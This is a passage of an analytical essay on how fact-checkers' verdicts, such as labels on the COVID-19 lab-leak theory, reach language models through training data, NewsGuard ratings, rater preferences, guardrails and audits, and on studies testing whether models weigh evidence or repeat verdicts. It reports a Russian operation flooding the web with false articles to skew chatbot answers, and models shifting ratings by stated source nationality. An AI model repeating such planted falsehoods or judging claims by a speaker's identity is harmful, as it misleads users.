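Their first argument is better suited to science than to fact-checking. Scientists can often wait for more data, but a fact-checker may have to deal with a post that is spreading today. Uygun Tunç and Tunç acknowledge that inductive risk may be a more serious problem for policy advice and for science done in a hurry. A uniform threshold would not avoid the issue, because a fact-checker who always labels claims below *p* = 0.1 behaves as if *S* were nine times *H*, even if they have never compared the two.

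The argument about justification is harder to answer. If a verdict depends on *H* being large, someone who thinks *H* is small has no reason to accept the verdict. Stewart similarly expects users who do not share a fact-checker's values to reject the results, whatever evidence the fact-checker adds. This is a good reason to publish the evidence separately from the decision to label.

Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, argues for giving values more influence than Douglas allows. Lewens agrees with Douglas that values are not evidence on plain factual questions. For example, the hardship of relocating residents needlessly has no bearing on whether a stretch of coast will collapse into the sea. But Lewens calls some hypotheses "mixed," a term from philosopher Anna Alexandrova, because defining their terms requires value judgments. Lewens also holds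 that a careful ethical argument is more than wishful thinking, since it has to stand up to criticism. If so, ethical reasons might legitimately support the evaluative part of a mixed hypothesis. Douglas could reply that values should settle the definitions before testing begins. Lewens answers, using a case from conservation biology, that in some sciences choosing the definitions is part of the research.

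Some disputed claims about COVID-19 are mixed in this sense. People who accept the 9% reduction in the Bangladesh trial can still disagree about whether masks "work," because the answer depends partly on how large a benefit is worth the trouble. Once people agree on a meaning, such as "reduces infections at all," only evidence can show whether masks do that.

The label "misleading" mixes facts and values more thoroughly. Stewart points out that it depends on what the fact-checker thinks readers already know and are likely to believe. In Stewart's example of a headline saying that a politician's tax plan would "oppress" churches, readers cannot separate the facts from their views about religion and the state. Yee, in *Machine Learning, Misinformation, and Citizen Science*, considers "misinformation" itself a value-laden concept. Lewens's argument may therefore justify a direct role for values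 in some "misleading" labels, if the fact-checker states those values. It does not support labeling the lab-leak theory "false", because where the virus came from is a purely factual question.

### Is a label itself evidence?

A person who trusts a "false" rating from a competent fact-checker can still be relying on evidence, because the rating is expert testimony, and people rely on testimony for most of what they know. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes citizens as depending on intermediaries to pass on trustworthy information. Suppose a fact-checker gives a "false" rating to 90% of the false claims it examines and 10% of the true ones. A reader who initially thought a claim had a 50% chance of being true should lower that to 10% on seeing the rating.

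A label's value as evidence depends on the fact-checker's threshold for applying it. If a fact-checker labels only claims they consider less than 20% likely to be true, readers learn that an expert thought the claim quite unlikely. If the threshold is 90%, readers learn only that the expert was less than 90% sure the claim was true, which is almost nothing. Readers who don't know the threshold can't distinguish the two cases. The more a fact-checker relaxes the standard for labeling dangerous claims, the weaker the label becomes as evidence about whether those claims are true. Elliott sees the same problem in science, where it would make little sense to believe a hypothesis if other scientists had presented the crucial evidence as good enough to act on but not good enough to believe.

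A label's value as testimony also depends on who assigned it. Yee describes a system that detects fake images on the Chinese platform Sina Weibo and was trained partly on labels from Xinhua, the state news agency. A "fake" label from Xinhua may reflect what the government wants people to doubt. In another project, paid members of the public judged whether rumors about an earthquake in Chile were credible. These annotators were less likely to follow an official line, but they had no special knowledge of what had happened.

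A second fact-checker's label adds little if both fact-checkers consulted the same experts. A rating is most useful to people who haven't seen the underlying evidence or can't judge it, and adds little for anyone else. It also loses value as that evidence goes out of date. PolitiFact's September 2020 rating still records how the evidence looked to one fact-checker that month, but anyone who knows why PolitiFact withdrew it should now give it very little weight.

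## How do fact-check verdicts get into a language model?

A fact-check verdict can influence a chatbot during and after training. Developers may train the model on fact-checkers' articles, on claims that fact-checkers have labeled, or on the preferences of raters who trust those labels. They may also favor text from highly rated websites. After training, they can compare the chatbot's answers with a list of false claims, or use such a list to test it. Some of these routes are well documented, but others are mostly inferred because commercial developers disclose little about their training data.

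### Articles in pretraining text

Fact-checkers publish on the open web, where most pretraining text comes from. About 60% of the text OpenAI used to train GPT-3, released in 2020, came from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. Developers have therefore almost certainly trained large models on many fact-checks, and on the much larger number of news stories that repeat them. But commercial developers do not usually list the pages they train on, so outsiders can only guess whether a particular article, such as PolitiFact's withdrawn fact-check of Li-Meng Yan, was used to train a particular chatbot.

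A full article is good training material because it contains the reasons for the verdict. The Yan article, for example, conceded that a natural virus might have escaped by accident. But a famous verdict mostly spreads in shorter forms, such as a headline or a passing reference to a "debunked" theory. Suppose 900 pages from 2020 call a theory "debunked" and 100 later pages call it "unproven." A model given only the claim minimizes its prediction error by giving "debunked" a probability of 90%, even if the later pages rest on better evidence. If the pages include dates, the model can learn that the right word depends on the year.

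Propagandists can exploit the effect of repetition by publishing many articles that make the same false claim. NewsGuard reports that one Russian influence operation published 6.3 million articles in 2025 to spread 207 false claims, or about 30,000 articles per claim. It blames such flooding for many of the false answers that leading chatbots give. NewsGuard sells a remedy, so it has an interest in that explanation. Chatbots can also find these articles when they search the web to answer a question, in which case the error doesn't come from training.

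### Ratings of whole websites

Developers can train less on websites they distrust, or leave them out. For GPT-3, OpenAI discarded most web pages from Common Crawl that did not resemble a reference collection of better text. It then trained on Wikipedia about 3.4 times over, but on less than half of the remaining Common Crawl text. OpenAI based these choices on its judgment of quality, not on fact-checks.

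Reliability ratings would create that dependence. In February 2023, NewsGuard (2023) began offering its data to AI companies under the slogan "Training Machines with Trust Data." It scores each website from 0 to 100 on nine criteria of journalistic practice, and it suggested using the scores in supervised learning, or training on examples with a known right answer. NewsGuard's *Detox Your AI* describes the current offer, which covers 35,000 sources. Developers can use the ratings in training or in retrieval, where a chatbot looks up documents while it answers.

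Microsoft is the only AI customer that NewsGuard names. McCoole (2023), in *How AI Companies Can Use NewsGuard Trust Data*, an article on NewsGuard's website, reports that Microsoft's Copilot, formerly Bing Chat, was the first to get access to the ratings. This shows that Microsoft had the ratings, but not that it trained a model on them, because a chatbot that searches the web can use ratings to choose its citations without any change to the model. McCoole adds that Copilot has been praised for more accurate answers, but gives no measurements.

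Even an accurate website rating doesn't distinguish between the site's individual claims. NewsGuard says its most important criterion is whether a site "repeatedly publishes false or egregiously misleading news", so verdicts on particular claims lower the whole site's score. A developer who weights text by that score will then train less on everything the site publishes, including its accurate reports on other subjects.

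For the lab-leak theory, the more important error is keeping a mistaken story from a trusted source. The Washington Post called the theory "debunked" in 2020 and took 15 months to correct the story. A developer who favored established newspapers would have kept that story and perhaps given it extra weight. Source ratings can protect a model from hoax sites, but they do little when reputable outlets all make the same mistake.

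Conservative critics object to the ratings themselves. Sibarium (2026) complains in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* that NewsGuard rates the Chinese state newspaper China Daily more than twice as reliable as the conservative American outlet Newsmax. Sibarium also recalls that NewsGuard cofounder Steven Brill suggested in 2020 that the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a "hoax." Brill's remark was hasty, but it is weak evidence about ratings that other people compile from written criteria.

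The comparison with China Daily is a better objection, because a state newspaper can follow many ordinary rules of journalism and still mislead readers on the subjects its government cares about most. NewsGuard seems to recognize the problem, because its chatbot, NewsGuard AI, excludes sites run by "hostile foreign adversaries" as well as sites that score below 60. A developer who licensed only the scores would have to add the rule about foreign adversaries separately.

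### Labeled claims as training examples

This route is the easiest to study because researchers publish many of their datasets. Little is known about whether commercial developers fine-tune chatbots on them. NewsGuard sells its own list of false claims, which it advertises as "machine-readable training text for generative AI," but the advertisement doesn't show who has trained on it.

*Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2023) gives the best account of how researchers prepare the labels. Two social scientists at the University of Bristol spent about eight months working with two data scientists who were building a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) to detect misinformation on Twitter. The resulting dataset has roughly 13,000 claims in 41 languages from 115 fact-checking organizations, and more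 than 20 million related tweets.

The organizations used many different ratings, so the team trained a model to sort the ratings into "factual," "misinformation" and "other." "Half true" became "misinformation." Inconclusive verdicts such as "not sure" went into "other," which the team then dropped. The team also dropped any claim on which the fact-checkers' verdicts differed. About 95% of the remaining claims were labeled "misinformation."

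Together, these choices leave no examples of claims for which the right answer is that nobody knows yet, though each choice makes sense for someone who needs two clean categories. The unanimity rule is also less strict than it sounds, because a verdict is automatically unanimous when only one organization has checked the claim. This is common, since fact-checkers seldom examine the same claim, as Lee and colleagues found when they compared Snopes with PolitiFact.

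Because of this imbalance, a classifier that always answered "misinformation" would be correct about 95% of the time. The team therefore reported a separate F1 score for each category, which combines the share of claims assigned to that category that belong there with the share of the category's claims that the classifier finds. Always answering "misinformation" would score 0.97 on misinformation and 0 on factual claims. The team considered adding articles from trusted news sources as more examples of factual text, but decided against it because a model might learn to tell the new data from the old instead of truth from falsehood.

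The team also tested the classifier on events that were absent from its training data, a harder test than a random sample. But fact-checkers had supplied the test labels too, so Domínguez Hernández and colleagues point out that a perfect score would mean only that the classifier predicted every label the fact-checkers had given. They use PolitiFact's withdrawal of the Yan fact-check to show how such labels can become outdated, and warn that fact-checkers do not always handle these changes in a way that lets developers update a model.

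The COVID-HeRA dataset consists of 61,286 tweets that two annotators sorted by whether they contained misinformation about COVID-19 and how dangerous it was. Asher, Bohlman and Kleyensteuber (2023) trained a classifier on some of the tweets in *Not cool, calm or collected* and warned that the categories might be obsolete. They noted that the dataset still treated support for the lab-leak theory as misinformation, although some US government agencies had come to consider a leak the most likely origin, and suggested that labels like this one might need correcting.

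Correcting them would take more than a search for the word "lab." Asher and colleagues give the example of a tweet in which someone demands that China "be held accountable" and shares a 2015 article from The Scientist magazine headlined "Lab-Made Coronavirus Triggers Debate." The article describes a real experiment on a different virus, but the tweet implies that the pandemic virus was also man-made, which nearly all the US intelligence agencies reject. Moving the tweet to "real news" would replace an outdated label with a misleading one. "Unproven" would be better, but COVID-HeRA has no such category.

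Some of the other labels depend on information the classifier never received. One tweet that began "To all those people who said 'COVID-19 is just like the flu'" was labeled as rebutting misinformation. The rebuttal was behind a link, and Asher and colleagues had removed the links before training. They also had to leave out tweets that were no longer online. When a platform deletes posts because of a verdict, that verdict affects later datasets even if nobody copies the label.

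About 95% of the claims in the Bristol dataset are misinformation, but fewer than 5% of the tweets in COVID-HeRA are. Before taking a new claim's wording into account, a classifier trained on the Bristol dataset would start with odds of about 19 to 1 that the claim is misinformation, while one trained on COVID-HeRA would start with odds of about 20 to 1 against. Neither percentage reflects how often people say false things online. Fact-checkers look for claims that seem wrong, while COVID-HeRA includes many ordinary tweets, such as an advertisement for apartment decor labeled "real news."

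### How a classifier learns certainty from doubtful labelers

A category also hides how confident the labeler was. Suppose that ten people examine a claim, each is 75% sure that it is false, and all ten mark it "false." Let *q* be the classifier's probability that the claim is false, and let *k* be the number of labelers who chose "false." Standard training minimizes

−[*k* ln *q* + (10 − *k*) ln(1 − *q*)]

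which is lowest at *q* = *k*/10. With all ten labels the same, the best value is 1, so training pushes the classifier towards certainty. In practice it stops a little short, because developers limit the training and because the same adjustable numbers have to serve many other claims. If each labeler had recorded "75%" instead, the best value of *q* would have been 0.75.

Near-certainty would be right if the ten people had started at even odds and each had found separate evidence. Each person's evidence would then multiply the odds of "false" by 3, giving combined odds of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. But if all ten had read the same WHO statement, they would have only one piece of evidence, and the right probability would still be 75%. The ten labels are identical in both cases, so the classifier cannot learn the difference from them.

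The second case seems closer to how people labeled claims about COVID-19, since many fact-checkers consulted the same agencies and the same few scientists. If labelers mark 100 claims false, are 75% sure of each label, and their confidence is justified, about 25 of the claims are true. A classifier trained on those labels will still classify nearly all 100 as false. Testing it on more labels from the same people will not expose the error, because about a quarter of those labels will be wrong too.

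The label also doesn't show how much evidence the labeler required, because a strict labeler and one worried about a deadly outbreak both write "false." The second may have had good reasons to act on weaker evidence, but those reasons applied to a decision about a single post. A chatbot trained on the label may later use it to answer a historian or a virologist, for whom a mistaken "false" could do far more harm than an unlabeled rumor.

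### Raters and their preferences

Preference training involves another group of people, the raters who compare a model's answers. In 2022 OpenAI published part of its instructions to the raters who evaluated InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They were to mark down clearly false information, such as the promotion of well-known conspiracy theories, but they had to decide which theories qualified. A rater who looked up the lab leak in early 2021 would have found major newspapers and fact-checkers calling it a conspiracy theory. Developers do not publish what raters read before choosing, so whether raters looked up such claims can only be inferred.

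The usual preference model works only with the choices. If a share *s* of raters prefer the answer that debunks a claim, the model's formula puts the gap in score, or reward, between the two answers at

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

With 95% of raters on the debunking side, the gap is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9.

| Raters who prefer the debunking answer | Gap in reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
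| 75% | 1.10 |
| 95% | 2.94 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

The gap measures agreement among raters. In 2020, 95% of raters might have preferred an answer that dismissed the 5G theory, and the same share might have preferred one that dismissed a laboratory accident. Both gaps would have been 2.9, although the evidence against the 5G theory was overwhelming and the evidence against an accident was thin. Raters can also agree for reasons unrelated to the claim, such as the debunking answer being better written.

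The next step can turn a modest majority among raters into a nearly uniform answer from the chatbot. Developers adjust the language model to earn high rewards, but usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. At the optimum, the model's original odds of giving one answer rather than the other are multiplied by *e* raised to the power of (gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward between the two answers and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model was equally likely to give either answer, only 60% of raters preferred the debunking one, and β is 0.1. The odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model debunks the claim 98% of the time. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, but it moves the model in the same direction.

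AI raters could make this worse. If a developer uses an existing model to compare answers, that model's choices may depend on verdicts from its own training. The new model would then learn those verdicts a second time, without anyone rechecking the evidence.

### Lists of false claims as guardrails

A guardrail works after training. The model drafts an answer, and separate software compares the draft with a list of claims labeled false and may block it, rewrite it or add a correction. The model stays the same, so a developer can undo a bad verdict by deleting one entry from the list. A verdict learned in training is much harder to remove, because it has no single location in the model.

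McCoole recommends NewsGuard's list of false claims for this purpose. NewsGuard's *False Claim Fingerprints Process* describes how a claim gets onto the list. Analysts tag a claim as "Claim Under Review" while they investigate, and add it to the list only if the evidence shows that it is "clearly false." Editors, including the company's chief executives, review the analysts' report on the evidence. Each entry also contains a separate assessment of the risk of harm.

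This is a better procedure than Facebook's 2021 rule against "man-made" claims, which depended on other people's verdicts. Each entry records harm separately, so analysts don't need to lower the standard of proof for dangerous claims, and customers can still act more cautiously on those. The main weakness is that the procedure is partly circular. Analysts may rely on "credible sources rated by NewsGuard" to decide that a claim is false, and NewsGuard then takes points off sites that repeatedly publish false claims. If the highly rated outlets are all wrong about something, the process may confirm their mistake. Analysts also use primary documents and outside experts, which should catch some of these errors, though many of the experts were overconfident in 2020 too.

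Another difficulty is matching a model's answer to the right claim. NewsGuard lists the claim that the virus is a man-made bioweapon as false, but since at least 2021 its policy has been to call a laboratory leak "unsubstantiated." Software has to match loosely to catch paraphrases of the bioweapon claim, but it could then also block an answer that only calls a laboratory accident possible. NewsGuard supplies sample wordings and keywords to help, but words like "Wuhan" and "laboratory" can appear in statements of either claim. How often deployed guardrails make matching errors of this kind is unknown.

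NewsGuard's own chatbot is the clearest example of a working system. According to NewsGuard, it draws only on sources that the company rates as generally reliable, from an inventory of more than 12,000 sites. It also uses a catalog of 64,000 examples of false claims. When one of these claims comes up, the chatbot is supposed to cite NewsGuard's debunking, so a reader can look at the evidence and disagree.

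### Lists of false claims as tests

The same lists are also used to test language models. In January 2023 NewsGuard reported prompting ChatGPT with 100 false narratives from its catalog, on subjects including COVID-19, Ukraine and school shootings. ChatGPT produced false or misleading claims in response to 80. This was a serious failing, but NewsGuard had chosen every prompt to invite a falsehood, so the 80% rate doesn't apply to ChatGPT's answers about the news in general. More recently, NewsGuard has tested 11 leading chatbots every month on false claims about controversial topics that it has already debunked, and found that they repeat the claims 35% of the time on average.

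NewsGuard also sells private audits of this kind. McCoole says the company began offering them after leading AI developers made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. The results are confidential and meant to let a developer "quantify improvements." If a developer keeps adjusting the model until its score improves, the verdicts on the list have in effect become training data. It is reasonable to assume some developers do this, since there is little other reason to pay for the audit, but none of NewsGuard's descriptions of the service documents a case.

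A test built only from false claims can also give a perfect score to a chatbot that rejects every controversial claim. Such a chatbot would have rejected the lab-leak theory in 2020 and airborne spread of the coronavirus in March of that year. To catch this fault, an auditor would need to include claims that are true but sound doubtful, and claims that remain open. NewsGuard already has open claims to use, because it keeps a category for claims under review.

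### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

The US government has meanwhile put pressure on NewsGuard over advertising, not AI. Advertisers use the ratings to avoid unreliable websites, and some conservative outlets with low scores believe this has cost them money. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who soon became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused NewsGuard of having "led collusive ad-boycotts," possibly in violation of antitrust law. The FTC demanded the company's records on May 20, 2025, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The demand covered communications, methods and journalistic materials going back to 2018, and NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages before refusing to provide more.

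When the FTC approved the merger of two advertising giants, Omnicom and Interpublic, it also set a condition that in effect barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard's services. NewsGuard (2026) filed a complaint in federal court on February 6, 2026, accusing the FTC of using its powers "to attack and punish a private news organization." In an order refusing to withdraw its demand for records, the FTC denied that it was retaliating for protected speech and said it needed the records to investigate collusion among advertisers.

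NewsGuard's defenders doubt that. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) cites the complaint's figure that NewsGuard has less than 0.1% of the market for keeping advertisements away from unsuitable content. NewsGuard's size makes a demand for nearly all its records look excessive, though a small company could in principle help organize a boycott. Ferguson's earlier public attacks also make retaliation a plausible motive.

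A court had already blocked a similar demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the press. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025) reports that a federal judge called that case "a straightforward First Amendment violation" in August 2025 and that a divided appeals panel left the court's order in place in October.

On April 16, 2026, the FTC dropped its demand to NewsGuard, saying that a settlement with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, had made the records unnecessary. The settlement bars the companies from directing advertisers' money according to views about the "veracity of news reporting" unless an advertiser asks them to. The R Street Institute welcomed the withdrawal in *A First Amendment Win* but noted that the Omnicom condition and the new restrictions remained in force.

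NewsGuard had asked for a preliminary injunction while the demand was still in force, and it argued that the settlement made one more necessary. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused it soon after the demand was withdrawn because the company had not shown irreparable harm, according to one of its lawyers. Her refusal left open whether the FTC had retaliated against NewsGuard. NewsGuard appealed, and in June it argued that the FTC's actions were restricting its speech by burdening it financially, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). The appeals judges heard the case in early October 2026 and questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm it had suffered, as Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported. Friedrich's refusal was still the latest ruling at that point.

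The restrictions apply to advertising companies, so AI developers can still license the ratings. The dispute is not evidence about whether the ratings are accurate, but it gives NewsGuard a financial reason not to offend the government. If NewsGuard ever raised a site's score under that pressure, a developer who received only the new score could not tell whether the change was based on evidence.

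### When the reasons reach the model too

A training example can include the reasoning behind a verdict as well as the verdict itself. For the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, the desired output in one example might be the single word "False." In another, it might be a short paragraph dated March 2020, explaining that the genome shows no clear sign of engineering, that this does not rule out the escape of a natural virus, and that nobody outside the laboratory has seen its records. Training on the second example makes the model more likely to produce all of those statements. A model that has learned them has some basis for answering questions about engineering differently from questions about an accident.

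The reasons given for a verdict have to be the ones that produced it. A developer could ask a language model to justify old "false" labels, but the justifications would be based on the labels. They would make the dataset look better supported without adding any evidence.

The training text also has to include the fact-checker's standard of proof, which even a good article may omit. PolitiFact, for example, explains its burden-of-proof rule on a separate page. A model trained on the full text of a fact-check could still learn to associate "False" with claims that were disproved, when the fact-checker meant that the speaker had failed to prove the claim.

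In preference training, giving the reasons for a verdict helps only if raters reward it. Suppose two answers reject the lab-leak theory, but one also explains what investigators don't know. If raters prefer the shorter, more confident answer, training will discourage the explanation, even if it is accurate. Raters told to penalize unjustified confidence would encourage the explanation instead.

Finally, the claim alone must not be enough to predict the verdict. If every example about the lab-leak theory ends in "False," whatever evidence comes before it, the model can ignore the evidence. It has to use the evidence only if the same claim also appears with different evidence and a different verdict. Changed verdicts can provide such examples, as long as the dataset keeps the old and new versions and the reasons for each.

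## Do models weigh the evidence or repeat the verdict?

If a chatbot calls the lab-leak theory unproven, it may be drawing on evidence from its training or copying the word "unproven" from recent news stories. Because the answer looks the same either way, researchers have to change one thing at a time, such as a name, a source or a date, and check whether the answer changes. They have done this for several features of a claim, but apparently never for the verdict alone.

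### Memory and hindsight

Tests of automated fact-checking use old claims, so a model can score well by using information that emerged after the claim was made. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) explain that a model may have learned the outcome in pretraining, or the system may retrieve web pages published after the claim. Their example is Facebook's ban on posts calling the virus man-made, which they date, as many others mistakenly do, to April 2020. A fact-checker at the time of the ban could not have known that Facebook would reverse it, but a model trained later could have learned this from its training data.

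To measure the effect of memory, researchers asked Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B to label 2,554 claims from the AVeriTeC dataset "True" or "False" without seeing any evidence. They then replaced names, places and dates with placeholders and asked again.

| | Original claim | Names masked |
|---|---|---|
| True claims the model called true (of 819) | 42.1% | 13.1% |
| False claims the model called false (of 1,735) | 84.6% | 93.7% |
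| Overall accuracy | 71.0% | 67.8% |

With the names masked, the model almost stopped recognizing true claims and scored no better than a program that always answers "False." Its accuracy fell by only three points because it lost about 238 correct answers on true claims but gained about 158 on false ones, so accuracy alone understates how much the names mattered. Microsoft's Phi-4 showed the same pattern, with recognition of true claims falling from 27.7% to 3.9%.

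Lu and Setiawan attribute most of the drop to memory. That is hard to prove, because masking removes the information needed to judge a claim along with the cues that trigger a memory of it. In one of their examples, the claim that Russia had developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19 became a claim that some place had developed a new vaccine to fight some person, because the masking software mislabeled COVID-19 as a person's name. The model rated the original claim true with full confidence and the masked version false. A sensible person could not check the masked version either and, if forced to guess, might also say "False," since most claims that reach fact-checkers are false.

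To separate the two effects, Lu and Setiawan repeated the test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. It could not have memorized their outcomes, so a drop in its score would have had to come from lost information. Instead, it recognized 68.6% of the true claims after masking, up from 39.4%. This is weaker support than it seems, because even with the names in place GPT-2-XL was right only 60.6% of the time, which is worse than always answering "False." It could barely use the information in a claim, so its result doesn't show how much losing that information would lower a better model's score.

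Their other argument is better. Masking lowered Qwen's average probability of "True" by 0.28 for true claims but only 0.09 for false ones. A general drift towards "False" should affect both. Part of that gap arises because the model already gave most false claims a low probability, which left less room for it to fall. Still, the names clearly helped the model tell true claims from false ones. The model may have associated them with a fact-checker's ruling, with news reports about the Russian vaccine, or just with the fact that Russia has vaccine laboratories. Only the first would count as repeating a verdict, and masking can't distinguish it from the other two.

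Lu and Setiawan also tried to remove the remembered outcomes. They trained a small classifier on a compressed version of Qwen's internal numbers, then measured how much information those numbers contained about a claim's outcome beyond what was in the evidence. Narrowing the classifier's input from eight numbers per claim to two cut this leakage from 0.168 to 0.046, on a scale where 1 would mean perfect prediction, while the classifier's F1 score fell only from 0.607 to 0.577. Penalizing the leakage directly during training hardly reduced it. About 0.03 remained whatever they tried, probably because knowing how a story ended overlaps with knowing whether the claim was true. The measure is imperfect, since a language model wrote the descriptions of the outcomes, and 41% of them contained verdict words or negations that partly gave away the label.

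### Evidence from after the claim

For the retrieval channel, Lu and Setiawan dated the web pages that AVeriTeC supplies with each claim and removed those from fact-checking sites. Qwen then judged 2,513 claims twice, once with only the pages they could date to before the claim and once with pages from any date, up to five per claim. Accuracy rose from 78.2% to 84.4%, a gain of 6.3 points before rounding.

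| Claims | Number | Earlier pages only | Pages from any date | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no page datable to before the claim | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| With at least one such page | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

The comparison in the top row is between having pages to read and having none, so Lu and Setiawan count only the 3.1 points as strict hindsight. That gain applies to fewer than half the claims, so it accounts for about 1.4 of the overall 6.3 points. Even the 3.1 is an upper limit, because they left out every page they could not date, including some that may well have been early enough. On another dataset, QuanTemp++, the overall difference was only 0.05 points, since almost none of its pages were newer than the claims.

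The results are also fairly good evidence that models use what they read. Without any pages, Qwen was right 75.3% of the time, so both sets of pages helped. The advantage of later pages grew when Lu and Setiawan told the model to rely on the evidence alone. But a later page may contain a verdict as well as evidence, because removing fact-checking sites doesn't remove news stories that report what the fact-checkers decided. This problem was much worse in older datasets. In MultiFC, the "evidence" often came from the article that announced the ruling, as *Missing Counter-Evidence* pointed out in 2022, so a model could copy the ruling.

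### Does the name of the source matter?

Verdicts are usually attributed to a named source, such as the CDC or PolitiFact. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested how much the stated source affects models' ratings of the same text. Four models, OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and one from the French company Mistral, each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, or 4,800 in total. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition named no author. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

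When the prompt named no author, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. Agreement fell in all four models when the prompt named the author as "a person from China." DeepSeek's ratings fell most, by about 6 points across all topics and by much more on politics and international relations.

| Model | Drop in agreement on politics and international relations, "a person from China" against no named author |
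|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 points |
| Mistral | 4.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | 2.6 points |

DeepSeek rated one statement in favor of Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when the same words were attributed to "a person from China." Its stated reason was that the view conflicted with the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's rating of a statement supporting universal public health care fell from 95% to 0% when the statement was attributed to an American. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models were judging whether the statement fitted what such a person would be expected to think. That is a plausible reading of the explanations, and such a judgment has little to do with weighing evidence or trusting a reliable source.

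The effects were much smaller for COVID-19. Mistral's agreement with statements about the pandemic's origin was 98.3% when the prompt credited them to Mistral, and about 94.5% to 94.8% when it credited them to the other models.

This experiment shows that a name can completely override the text in some cases, but it is weaker evidence about misinformation labels. Many of the statements were opinions, and none of the conditions named a fact-checker or a health agency. A fact-checker's name can also be a legitimate reason to change one's mind, while a stranger's nationality usually isn't. To test whether models trust PolitiFact too much, researchers would first have to establish how much models should trust it.

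### Training data or a developer's rule?

A chatbot may also reject a claim because of a rule its developer set, whatever its training text contained. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to distinguish such rules, which they call guardrails, from bias in the data. In March 2025 they repeatedly asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral to rate six world leaders and several countries on a five-point scale.

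DeepSeek rated China and its leader, Xi Jinping, more favorably when asked in Chinese than when asked the same question in English. The model was the same, so the difference probably came from what people write in each language. But its developer could also have trained it to be more careful in Chinese.

The team then told GPT-4o and DeepSeek what opinion to hold of a leader and asked how far they agreed with false statements about that leader. As the assigned opinion became more favorable, both models agreed more with false praise, such as the claim that Vladimir Putin rides bears, and mostly agreed less with false attacks. However, DeepSeek rejected a false report that Xi was under house arrest whatever opinion it had been told to hold. This could be a sign of a fixed rule, but the team tested only one attack per leader, so the cause may be something particular to that statement. DeepSeek's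 response also stayed the same for a false claim about the wife of French president Emmanuel Macron, and Chang and colleagues suspect that the claim's reference to gender contributed.

The most direct evidence came from the reasoning text that some models produce before they answer. DeepSeek's reasoning when it rated Xi included a reminder to acknowledge his role in China's development "while avoiding commentary on domestic policies." That looks very much like a rule, but a model can also pick up cautious phrases from its training data, and its written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer.

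Outsiders have less information about most chatbots. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) had to infer the rules from the answers alone. In late 2024 they asked seven chatbots 5 to 15 questions about each of nine conspiracy theories. The chatbots' resistance to the theories was uneven, and the protections seemed strongest where an answer might look racist or concerned a national trauma such as the attacks of September 11, 2001. This suggests that the chatbots were responding to more than the strength of the evidence. The unevenness could also come from the training data, since people have been publishing theories about the Kennedy assassination for six decades. The nine theories did not include any about the origin of COVID-19.

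### When a journal retracts a paper

A retracted paper is a useful test case because its text stays the same and only its status changes, much as with a withdrawn fact-check. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) chose 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention, gave three open models their titles and abstracts, and asked whether each had been retracted. All the retractions happened at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B identified 29 (18%), Gemma 3 27B identified 25 and DeepSeek R1 identified 19. All three models missed the same 125 papers.

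The three models rarely made the opposite mistake of saying a paper had been retracted when it hadn't. Across 34,070 unretracted papers, they did this a total of 55 times when they had the full text, or in about 0.1% of their usable answers. So the retractions had left some trace in the models, though seldom a strong one.

The models' reasons were less accurate than their verdicts. Gemma correctly said that a famous superconductivity paper had been retracted, but gave "data fabrication" as the reason. The journal's notice was about inaccurate accounts of the materials, measurements and data processing, and concerns about the reliability of the resistance data. Gemma seems to have learned that the paper was retracted and filled in a typical reason. The models also could not have worked out the answer from the papers themselves. When Thelwall asked them to look for clear errors in ordinary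 published articles, Gemma reported errors in nearly every article.

Thelwall's prompts may have lowered the scores. Models often replied that the supplied text didn't mention a retraction, as if the question were only about that text. They also had no web access, and a chatbot that searches for a paper can find the retraction notice. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of the same problem in a newer open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which confidently repeated an invalidated scientific claim.

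### When medical advice changes

Medicine offers many more changed verdicts than fact-checking. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected 16,501 conclusions from Cochrane reviews and found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. The verdict had changed for 512 of them, or a third. In 2011, for example, a review found too little evidence that long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 there was enough to support a small benefit. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a firm verdict, the reverse of what happened with the lab-leak labels.

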